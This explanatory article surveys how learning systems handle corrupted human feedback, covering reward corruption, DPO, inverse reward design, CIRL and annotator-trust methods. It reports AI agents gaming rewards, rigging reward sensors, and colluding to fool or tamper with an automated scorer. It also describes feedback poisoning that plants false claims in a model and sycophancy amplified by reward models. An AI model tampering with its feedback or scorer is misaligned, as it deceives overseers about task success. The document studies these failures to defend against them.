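# Should an agent treat a corrupted observation of human preference as evidence or noise?

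## What it means for an observed preference to be corrupted

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn what people want from feedback. A person picks the better of two chatbot answers, scores a robot's work or presses a thumbs-up button, and a training procedure adjusts the system to earn more approval. Researchers call feedback corrupted when it does not match what the person wants, as when a rater clicks the wrong button, a sensor fails or somebody lies. They disagree about what a learning system should do with it. Some treat it as evidence, because a system with a good account of how errors arise can often still infer the preference behind them. Others treat it as noise that the system should average away, correct for or throw out.

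### How an agent learns from feedback

An agent is a system that chooses actions, and its situation is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent takes an action and moves from its current state to a new one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. It also receives a reward, a number that represents how good the outcome is. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

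In a standard MDP, the number that reaches the agent always matches the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. Without it, the true reward, which is what the person values, can differ from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) connects the two with a corruption function, a rule that turns true reward into observed reward and may differ from state to state. An MDP with this addition is called a corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into the maximum in the shower but may change nothing in the kitchen.

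Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, meaning how much less true reward it gets than an optimal agent that knew the environment. Suppose the robot stands in the shower for 100 steps, observing a reward of 1 at each step while the true reward is 0. A robot that knew about the fault could have earned a true reward of 80 by cleaning. The robot in the shower observes a total reward of 100, the maximum, but its regret is 80.

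People often find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on one, so much feedback comes as preference labels. A preference label is a record that a person judged one option better than another. To get from labels to rewards, a learner needs an assumption about how people choose, and the most common one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

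Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. The probability of choosing A is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. A person who follows this formula picks the lower-reward option 27% of the time when the difference is 1, so a single surprising label does not prove that anything went wrong.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers use the formula to train language models. They first train a reward model, a neural network that assigns each response a number, so that its numbers make the recorded labels as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

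Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the labels, using an implied reward based on how much more probable a response has become than it was under the starting model. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes DPO as the foundation of modern preference-alignment methods.

Neither procedure, in its basic form, accounts for reversed labels. DPO takes a larger training step when the model's implied ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the model is wrong, but it also means that a reversed label on an easy pair produces one of the largest steps, which harms the model.

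### Four causes of corruption

A rater who means to click the left-hand answer but hits the right-hand one has made a random slip. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models such slips with a single flip rate, ε, the probability that a preference label is reversed before the learner sees it. Random slips tend to cancel because they favour neither answer. More exactly, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that errors fade as labels accumulate if they are independent across raters and over time and centre on a stable preference.

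A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too heavy has a systematic error, so weighing the flour again does not help. The robot's shower sensor has the same kind of fault, as does a robot that learns by watching a supervisor and misreads one particular gesture as a wish to stay where they are. Systematic error can occur even when no hardware fails. Everitt and colleagues also cite a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The score worked as its designers had written it, but it was the wrong measure of what they wanted. Everitt and colleagues consider corruption a harder problem than ordinary noise because the observed reward may be wrong even on average.

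People can share a systematic error too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common faults in preference data. Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses to each of those prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more frequent as the number of samples grew. The experiment measured reward models, not raters, but Shapira and colleagues also prove that, under weak optimisation and a preference model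 that fits the population, a learned reward tilts towards agreement exactly when the raters' own choices do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that prolonged stress may cause raters' judgements to all shift the same way, but so far they have only a plan for testing this.

Random slips and systematic errors are accidental corruption, since nobody chose them in order to mislead the learner. In adversarial corruption, somebody misleads the learner on purpose, as when a restaurant owner posts one-star reviews of the restaurant next door. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and up- or downvotes, can plant false claims in a model that then repeats them to everyone. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) simulated dishonest votes on a public Bradley–Terry ranking of language models and raised some models by as many as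 20 places.

The remaining cause is the agent's own action, usually called tampering. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The true reward is the user's satisfaction by the standards they held before the assistant began to influence them. Real agents have targeted their feedback more directly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test that worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer.

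These categories overlap. The faulty wiring in the shower example is accidental, but the sensor fails only when the robot stands in the water, and a robot that maximises observed reward has an incentive to stay there.

All four causes presuppose a true preference from which the feedback departs, and sometimes there may be none. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort raters' responses into four types:

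- non-attitudes, where the rater has no view and answers because the task requires an answer;
- constructed preferences, which the rater puts together on the spot and might put together differently tomorrow;
- measurement artefacts, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting;
- genuine preferences.

The distinction affects results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. No method can recover a true preference from a non-attitude. Disagreement between two raters is also not always an error, since one reader may want detail that another finds tedious. The analysis below applies when a person has a preference and the question is whether the feedback reflects it.

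### Evidence, noise and two other responses

Treating an observation as evidence means modelling how it arose and updating on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method. The learner starts with a probability for each possible reward function, multiplies each by the probability that a person with those values would have given this feedback, and rescales the results to sum to one. Preference labels are the simplest case, because the person chose between two options that both parties could see. The method also covers less explicit feedback. If somebody switches a robot off in a panic, for example, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward. To account for corruption, the learner calculates how probable the observation would be given both the person's values and the ways the signal might have gone wrong.

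A learner that treats the observation as noise tries to form an estimate that errors will not change much. It can average many labels, adjust its training for a known flip rate, or discard labels that look wrong. None of these methods requires working out what any particular wrong label meant.

Discarding the labels of a rater who is reliably wrong removes the damage but also wastes information, because someone who nearly always picks the worse option is as useful as someone who nearly always picks the better one. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a signed trust value for each rater. Their method uses a rater's labels as given when the value is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and inverts them when it is negative.

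Two further responses do not change how the agent interprets the signal. First, designers can change how they collect feedback. If the robot learns the shower's value only while standing in it, nothing contradicts the false maximum. If it can also learn that value while in the hallway, the two readings will conflict. Everitt and colleagues call an arrangement like this decoupled. They also study an agent that optimises less hard by picking at random among the options above some reward threshold. If good options far outnumber corrupt ones, a random pick will usually be a good one.

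### What one label is worth

A small calculation shows where evidence and noise coincide. Suppose a person definitely prefers either A or B, the learner starts with even odds, and one label arrives in favour of A. If the person prefers A, this label has probability 1 − ε. If the person prefers B, it has probability ε. Bayes' rule gives

P(person prefers A, given a label for A) = (1 − ε) / ((1 − ε) + ε) = 1 − ε

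At a flip rate of 0.1, the probability that the person prefers A is 90%. At 0.5 it is 50%, and the learner should ignore the label. At 0.9 it is 10%, and the learner should conclude that the person probably prefers B.

Flip rates near or above one half do occur. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates noise of 3.58% in the public dataset HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. These are the shares of labels that an analysis flagged, and they may include close calls where either answer is honest. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels on two simulated robot-hand datasets contradicted the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of cases. The raters may have been judging by a different standard, but for a learner whose target is the programmed reward, the effect is the same as if the labels had been flipped.

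If the learner does not know the flip rate and assigns equal probability to 0.1 and 0.9, a label for A has a 90% chance of being correct in the first case and a 10% chance in the second. These average to 50%, so the label carries no information about the preference.

More labels from the same source do not help. If nine out of ten labels favour A, two explanations fit them equally well: the person prefers A and the source is wrong 10% of the time, or the person prefers B and the source is wrong 90% of the time. Each is about 43 million times as probable as either of the other two combinations of preference and error rate, so the learner becomes almost certain that one of the two is correct but cannot tell which. Trusting the source more at the start helps only to a limited extent. If the learner initially gives the 10% error rate a probability of 80%, one label for A raises the probability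 of A to 74%, and a long run of labels, nine in ten of them for A, raises it only to 80%.

Hosseini and colleagues face the same problem on a larger scale. Reversing the sign of both every reward difference and every annotator's trust value leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. With several annotators, their method selects the direction that the majority supports, which is correct if reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. A single comparison whose answer the learner already knew would also help determine the correct direction.

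When the flip rate is known, evidence and noise lead to one formula. Write d for the reward lead of A over B and σ(d) for the Bradley–Terry probability that goes with it. Then

P(label for A) = (1 − ε) × σ(d) + ε × σ(−d)

Chowdhury and colleagues start from this expression when they correct for noise, and a Bayesian learner would use it to update on the label as evidence. With a lead of 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, about 80% of labels favour A, compared with 88% of clean labels. A learner that ignores the flips will infer a lead of only 1.4, however many labels it collects. A learner that accounts for them recovers the lead of 2, whether its designer calls this correcting for noise or updating on evidence.

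The noise treatment and the Bayesian learner can disagree when the flip rate ε is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is below one half, as work on label noise commonly does, and under that assumption nine labels out of ten for A settle the matter in favour of A. A Bayesian learner that gives even odds to flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 stays at 50% after the same ten labels. If the source is honest, the noise treatment reaches the right answer and the Bayesian learner misses it. But if the source is reversed, the noise treatment is wrong, and further labels will only make it more confident. An agent cannot use the labels to decide between the two assumptions. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that no agent can be sure of doing well when there is no limit on what the corruption can look like.

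## Inferring the true preference from a corrupted signal

No agent can handle every corruption, so a learner that treats corrupted feedback as evidence needs a model of how the feedback gets corrupted. If that model is roughly right, the learner keeps information that averaging or filtering would lose. It can also identify which of its conclusions rest on weak evidence and treat them cautiously. It gains nothing by interfering with its own feedback, and it can learn from an annotator who is consistently wrong.

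### Maximising true reward instead of observed reward

In the CRMDPs of Everitt and colleagues, all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each state s,

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

where C_s is the corruption function for that state. The robot receives only the observed reward, and in the shower a reading of 1 is compatible both with a true reward of 1 and a working sensor, and with a true reward of 0 and a short circuit.

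The robot therefore holds a belief that assigns a probability to each CRMDP it might be in. Everitt and colleagues compare two agents that share this belief but use it differently. The reinforcement learning (RL) agent chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward, while the corrupt reward (CR) agent chooses the one with the highest expected true reward. Over a long enough run, both typically start by exploring, but they differ in how they act on what they have learned.

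Suppose that cleaning the kitchen earns 0.8 per step, that the kitchen sensor is known to work, and that the reward reading in the shower is always 1. The robot assigns a 30% probability to a short circuit, in which case standing in the shower is worth 0. The RL agent compares 1 with 0.8 and stands in the shower. The CR agent values the shower at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so it goes back to the kitchen.

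The CR agent's choice depends on its beliefs about faults. If it had thought the short circuit only 10% likely, it would have valued the shower at 0.9 and stood there too. A designer who knows that water damages electronics can build that knowledge into the robot's starting beliefs. Without such knowledge, the CR agent may do no better than the RL agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that in some environments both do almost as badly as possible.

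### Why an agent that uses evidence has no reason to corrupt it

An RL agent has a motive to tamper with its sensor, because making the sensor read 1 forever would achieve everything the agent was built to achieve. A CR agent lacks that motive, because rigging the sensor does not change the true reward. The agent also knows that it rigged the sensor, so it learns nothing from a later reading of 1. Tampering leaves it worse off, because an accurate reading would have helped it find out what the person wants.

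Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that this argument needs more than a good intention. Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal. They describe a chess program that assigns a probability of 2/3 to its owner wanting it to win and 1/3 to its owner wanting it to lose. The program can keep the position level, which is worth 0 either way, or lose, which is worth −1 if the owner wants a win and +1 if the owner wants a loss. It can also rig its reward sensor to always read 1.

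A naive version of the program assumes that every reading is accurate. If it loses the game with a rigged sensor, the reading is 1. Only an owner who wanted a loss would have given a reward of 1 for losing, so the program becomes certain that the owner wanted a loss and values the lost game at 1. Because it can predict this, it prefers losing with a rigged sensor to keeping the position level. It therefore tampers with the sensor even though its goal is to satisfy the owner's true wishes. Everitt and Hutter prove that, in general, this naive agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

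The program models its sensor incorrectly. A rigged sensor reads 1 whether the owner wanted a win or a loss, so the reading should leave the probabilities at 2/3 for a win and 1/3 for a loss. A lost game is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, less than the 0 for a level position. A program that modelled its sensor correctly would leave the sensor alone and keep the position level.

This is an instance of a general rule. Before an agent makes an observation, the average of the beliefs it might end up with must equal the belief it holds now:

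sum over readings r of P(r | action) × P(wish | r, action) = P(wish)

With an uncorrupted sensor, the chess program expects a lost game to produce a reading of +1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. A reading of +1 would make it certain that the owner wanted a loss, and a reading of −1 would rule this out. On average, then, the probability it gives to the owner wanting a loss stays at 1/3. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge: seeing milk inside should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. An agent that obeys the rule cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

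A designer could in principle enforce the rule by giving the agent a correct model of every way its sensor can fail. Everitt and Hutter fear that this will be too hard in most cases, especially when the agent represents the world in a form its designers cannot read, as a neural network does. They propose restricting the agent's actions instead, in a way that doesn't require the designer to list which actions count as tampering. The agent predicts the readings an action will lead to twice, once from its model of the world and once from its beliefs about the owner's wishes, and it may take the action only if the two predictions match. In the chess example, the agent predicts from its world model that losing with a rigged sensor will give a reading of 1 with certainty, but from its beliefs about the owner's wishes it predicts a 1 with probability 1/3. Because the predictions differ, the agent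 may not take the action.

Everitt and Hutter tested the restriction in a small simulation with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. The ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state that gave the maximum reward of 3 regardless of the true reward. The restricted agent usually had only undistorted states to choose from. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two sets of predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. The restriction removes only the incentive to tamper, so the agent might still damage its sensor by accident.

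An agent that obeys the averaging rule may still be able to interfere with what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes unriggable learning processes, whose expected conclusion the agent cannot steer, from uninfluenceable ones, in which the agent learns about facts that its actions do not change. For example, suppose an agent thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and it can rewire the microphone so that each word comes out as the other. Rewiring leaves the expected belief at 50% for each drink, so it satisfies the averaging rule. But if the agent then takes the swapped word as the definition of what to serve, it will always bring the wrong drink. When a process is riggable, the agent may even accept an outcome that is certain to be worse under every possible reward function in order to push its learning in a convenient direction.

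The argument that an agent has no reason to corrupt the signal therefore holds for an uninfluenceable process, but designers must do a lot of work in advance to specify such a process. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a robot that learns its goal by asking a parent. The designers would have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the robot could not satisfy the definition in an unintended way.

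### Reading a written reward as a clue

A hand-written reward function can also be corrupted evidence, as the boat-racing score was. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat a written reward as an observation about the designer's intention and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of a designer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. Alice tests it on ground with dirt and grass but no lava, and her reward function leaves lava out. If the robot encounters lava after deployment and takes the reward function literally, it will drive through the lava when that is the shortest route.

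Inverse reward design (IRD) starts from the assumption that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the behaviour produced by the written reward is in training, judged by the intended reward. The number β measures how competent the designer is. At β = 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each possible intention:

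P(intended reward | written reward) ∝ P(intended reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

The term Z sums exp(β × V) over every reward the designer could have written. It stops the robot from favouring an intention merely because every behaviour scores highly under it. If Alice would have been delighted with any behaviour, the robot learns little from her choice of this reward.

Suppose two possible intentions agree about dirt, grass and the target, but one is indifferent to lava and the other gives it a penalty of 10. No behaviour in training touches lava, so V and Z are the same for both. The written reward therefore can't distinguish them, and reading it leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged. Under IRD, Alice's reward is informative about grass but not about lava.

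The robot still has to decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut across one patch of lava saves time worth 6 points, and the robot gives equal probability to a lava penalty of 0 and of 10. On average the shortcut gains 6 − 5 = 1 point, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample possible intentions from its belief and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. In the worst case the penalty is 10 and the shortcut loses 4 points, so the robot goes round the lava.

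"Inverse Reward Design" (IRD) tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps added 5% lava. Robots that used IRD with cautious planning entered lava cells less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test some cells looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot went to these cells if they were closer. IRD left open which sensor the designer cared about, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

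The harder tests removed the label for lava and gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each cell. IRD still helped when the simulated designer trained a reward function directly on those measurements. Every method did worse when the designer first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target before the reward was calculated.

A robot this cautious avoids anything it does not understand, so it will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as unexpected lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better. Getting more rewards from designers also helps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as observations of one intention. If one of the environments contains lava, the reward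 written for it supplies the information about lava that Alice's reward omitted.

The 2017 method also requires the intended reward to be a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps that form for the written reward but allows any set of intended rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible. The assumption about errors is harder to relax. IRD assumes that the designer is roughly competent in training and makes independent mistakes. If designers share a systematic bias, such as always underrating comfort, the formula will count the bias as part of what they want. The experiments could not test for this because they used simulated designers.

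### When the person is trying to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea from written rewards to actions. It defines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which does not. Both receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, making two staples earns 1.02 and making one of each earns 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that the human strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human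 should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later, and a robot that assumes every demonstration is the human's best immediate choice will misinterpret the evidence. In a separate navigation experiment, the robot had the least regret when it expected the human to be fairly good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not tell similar rewards apart.

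Everitt and colleagues describe CIRL as one approach to building CR agents. They report that AI safety researchers disagreed, in informal discussions, about whether it is vulnerable to corruption. Some said a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt what it treats as evidence. Others replied that the agent observes only the human's behaviour, which depends on the reward, so the agent is as vulnerable as an RL agent.

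A counterexample shows how a CIRL agent can fail even when it has no motive to tamper. In simplified form, a robot and a person move together between two rooms. The robot can choose the room itself or let the person influence where they go. Whenever they are in the second room, the robot sees the person signal that they want to stay, but half of the time they both end up in the first room anyway. One explanation is that the person likes the second room but manages to stay only half of the time. The other is that the robot's camera is faulty in that room, and the person is actually asking to leave and succeeds half of the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, and nothing the robot sees in the first room helps it tell them apart. If the robot considers a working camera more likely than a faulty one, it will go to the second room and stay there permanently, which is the worst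 thing it could do if the camera is in fact faulty.

The robot ends up in the corrupted room because that room looks the most attractive. It never tries to fool itself, so the argument that it has no reason to corrupt its signal is correct about its motives, but the result is the same as if it had sought corruption. Everitt and colleagues note that this example was harder to construct than one for an RL agent, which suggests that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable in practice.

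### Learning whom to trust

The robot in the two rooms had a single source of evidence. When several people give feedback, a learner can compare them and estimate how reliable each one is. In the method of Hosseini and colleagues, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), annotators compare pairs of clips of a robot's behaviour. TTP learns one reward function R for everybody and a signed trust value α_k for each annotator k:

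P(annotator k prefers clip A to clip B) = σ(α_k × ΔR)

Here ΔR is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. With α_k = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. With α_k = 0, the annotator picks either clip with equal probability. With α_k = −1, the annotator picks the worse clip as often as an annotator with α_k = 1 picks the better one.

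TTP learns the trust values by gradient descent, changing each one in small steps that make the recorded labels more probable. For a single label, the gradient is

(σ(α_k × ΔR) − y) × ΔR

where y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. Each step moves α_k in the opposite direction to the gradient. Suppose that the reward function currently puts A ahead by 2 and that trust starts at 0, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.5.

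- A reliable annotator chooses A. The gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so trust rises.
- An adversarial annotator chooses B. The gradient is (0.5 − 0) × 2 = +1, so trust falls below zero.
- An annotator who answers at random chooses each clip half of the time. The two gradients cancel, and trust stays near zero on average.

Suppose an annotator answers at random and their trust has drifted up to 1, so the predicted probability that they choose A is 0.88. The average gradient is then (0.88 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.76, which pushes trust back down. At −1, the gradient has the opposite sign and pushes trust back up.

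The formula inverts the labels of an annotator with a trust of −1 without a separate step. When this annotator chooses B, the formula gives that label a probability of 1 − σ(−ΔR), which equals σ(ΔR), the same probability it gives to a fully trusted annotator choosing A. The label therefore changes the reward function just as a reliable label for A would.

Hosseini and colleagues trace both parts of this idea to earlier research on crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label or rank a fixed collection of items. Crowd-BT gives each worker a probability of reporting the correct comparison, so it can correct for malicious workers who reverse their answers. GLAD gives each worker an expertise score that can be positive, zero or negative. TTP applies signed trust to a reward function that scores unlabelled behaviour and guides a robot's training.

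The two formulas describe different kinds of error. In Crowd-BT, a worker who is right 90% of the time still reverses 10% of labels even when one option is overwhelmingly better, which fits someone who occasionally presses the wrong button by accident. In TTP, an annotator with a trust of 0.5 makes many mistakes on close calls but picks the better clip more than 99% of the time when the gap is 10, as someone who only roughly understands the task might.

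### How well signed trust works

Hosseini and colleagues first tested TTP on simulated data, where they knew the true reward. They generated 500 clips and gave each of four simulated annotators a private block, from which the annotator labelled 256 pairs. No two annotators saw the same pair, so the learner could detect disagreement only because one reward function had to explain all the labels. The researchers ran each test with 200 random seeds and counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

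| Annotators | Correct when the reward function starts at zero | Correct when it starts large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero with three reliable annotators and one adversary, the learner gave the reliable annotators an average trust of about 0.84 and the adversary about −0.84. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, it chose the wrong direction every time.

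TTP inverted some milder adversaries but not others. Some annotators preferred the worse clip only weakly, so their answers on close pairs were almost random. TTP gave them negative trust in proportion to the strength of their preference. Other annotators were adversarial on only some of their labels. Those who were adversarial on half received a trust of about zero, and those who were adversarial on a quarter received a slightly positive value. TTP thus reduces the weight of these annotators instead of inverting them, which is sensible because labels with a flip rate of 0.5 carry no information. An adversary can therefore avoid inversion by mixing honest and dishonest answers, although the correct direction still emerged in all of these runs.

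The researchers then used TTP to train simulated robots. They built it on PEBBLE, an existing method that learns from comparisons and treats all annotators alike. They compared it with PEBBLE itself and with two methods that handle errors label by label. RIME looks for labels likely to be wrong, and MCP blends labelled examples to dilute mistakes. An agent trained directly on the true reward served as the upper benchmark. Three annotators were reliable and one was adversarial, and each learning curve averaged 10 runs.

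In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the agent with the true reward. RIME levelled off at about half TTP's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed close to zero. In a running task, TTP scored about 800 and the best alternative, RIME, scored at most 570. TTP also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. When a random annotator replaced the adversary, the other methods came much closer to TTP. Most of TTP's advantage therefore comes from handling an annotator who is consistently wrong, which RIME and MCP were not designed to do. All the annotators were simulated, and real people are unlikely to be so consistent.

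The most direct evidence for inversion comes from a walking task with five annotators. Hosseini and colleagues compared a group of two reliable and three random annotators with a group in which an adversary replaced one random annotator. After 500 comparisons, the score was 533 for the group with the adversary and 263 for the group without one. An adversary gave better results than a random annotator in three of the four such pairs of groups they could compare, although the advantage had gone by 3,000 comparisons. A learner that filtered out the adversary could not have gained this advantage.

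On the walking task, TTP outperformed the older approach of giving each annotator a probability of being correct, which in principle can also represent reliable, random and adversarial annotators. With two reliable annotators, two random ones and an adversary, the older approach levelled off at about 850 and later became unstable, while TTP held steady at about 950. Much of TTP's performance depended on an extra training step that reduces the influence of low-trust annotators on the reward. Without that step, TTP stalled at about 550 because the random annotators were still affecting the reward function.

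### Why the majority has to be reliable

TTP fails completely with three adversaries because of the sign ambiguity described earlier. The labels fit the true reward and its negation equally well, and under the negation, the good annotators are the adversaries. The difference doesn't matter for predicting labels, but an agent trained on the negated reward will work towards the worst outcomes.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine every reward difference and every trust value, apart from this choice of sign, if the comparisons link all the clips together and the annotators overlap on enough pairs with unequal rewards. TTP fixes the overall scale by setting the largest trust value to 1 or −1. The proof does not cover their experiments, which gave the annotators separate pairs.

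In TTP, the sign depends on how training begins. The reward function starts at zero and all annotators start with equal trust, so the first step works like a vote. If more annotators favour good behaviour than oppose it, the reward function takes a small step in the right direction. Annotators who agree with the reward function then gain trust and those who disagree lose trust, which strengthens the original direction. If the reward function instead starts with large random values, it already has an arbitrary direction, and the same feedback strengthens that. The second column of results in the table shows the damage from starting this way.

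A wider test covered all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial annotators in a group of ten. TTP found the correct direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversaries, and did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal. Random annotators mattered little unless there were many of them and the other two groups were close in size. TTP therefore requires more reliable annotators than adversaries, but the reliable ones can make up less than half of the group.

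To remove this dependence on numbers, Hosseini and colleagues suggest that future methods fix the direction with evidence from outside the group.

### Inferring reliability in language-model training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply similar reasoning to language models. Like Crowd-BT, their method gives each annotator a probability of being correct, η. It then estimates, for every label, the probability w that this particular label is correct:

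w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

Here p is the probability the language model being trained currently gives to the labelled preference. Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives their choice a probability of 0.2. Then w is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, so the label still counts as probably right. If the model gives the choice a probability of only 0.02, w drops to 16%, and the label counts mostly as evidence for the opposite preference.

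RE-PO uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first calculates w for each label. It then trains the model with a weight of w on the recorded preference and 1 − w on its reverse, and moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels. The procedure goes back to the 1979 Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the true answers and each annotator's error rates together.

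Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges a system's answers against a set of reference answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The training data for these tests did not identify the annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one person. The improvement must have come from judging individual labels against the model's own predictions. With training data from MultiPref, which has 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B.

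RE-PO's gains depend on the settings. The largest, 7 points for Mistral-7B, came from starting the annotator's reliability at 0.9. With a starting value of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the gain was between 2 and 3 points. In two of the eight combinations of model and training method, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain had a higher length-adjusted score than RE-PO.

Like TTP, RE-PO needs an anchor. Every annotator begins with a reliability of at least 0.5, so the learner initially treats the labels as credible, then relies increasingly on the language model to assess them as training continues. Cao and colleagues prove that if the model's preferences match the true ones exactly, the estimated reliabilities converge to the correct values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. They also acknowledge that a model that is badly misaligned at the start could assign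 high confidence to wrong labels, in which case RE-PO might fail to remove the errors.

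## Correcting or discarding corrupted labels as noise

TTP and RE-PO must estimate how much to trust each annotator, and both can fail if they initially trust the wrong ones. A learner that treats corruption as noise needs much less information. If labels flip at random, it needs only the flip rate and doesn't have to identify which labels are wrong. The correction requires only a change to the loss function in existing training, and under some assumptions the result is guaranteed to be within a certain distance of the best possible one.

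### Undoing random flips on average

A loss function measures how badly a model fits a label, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The idea of correcting the loss for wrong labels comes from classification. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes a corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues (2013) devised for classifiers such as spam filters. For a spam filter, the correction uses the rate at which spam is mislabeled as legitimate and the rate at which legitimate email is mislabeled as spam. Averaged over the labeling errors, the corrected loss on the noisy label equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

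Chowdhury and colleagues apply this idea to DPO, where a single flip rate ε is enough. Write L(w, l) for the DPO loss on a label that ranks answer w above answer l, and L(l, w) for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss, L̂, should equal the clean loss on average, whichever answer is really better. That gives two conditions:

(1 − ε) × L̂(w, l) + ε × L̂(l, w) = L(w, l)

(1 − ε) × L̂(l, w) + ε × L̂(w, l) = L(l, w)

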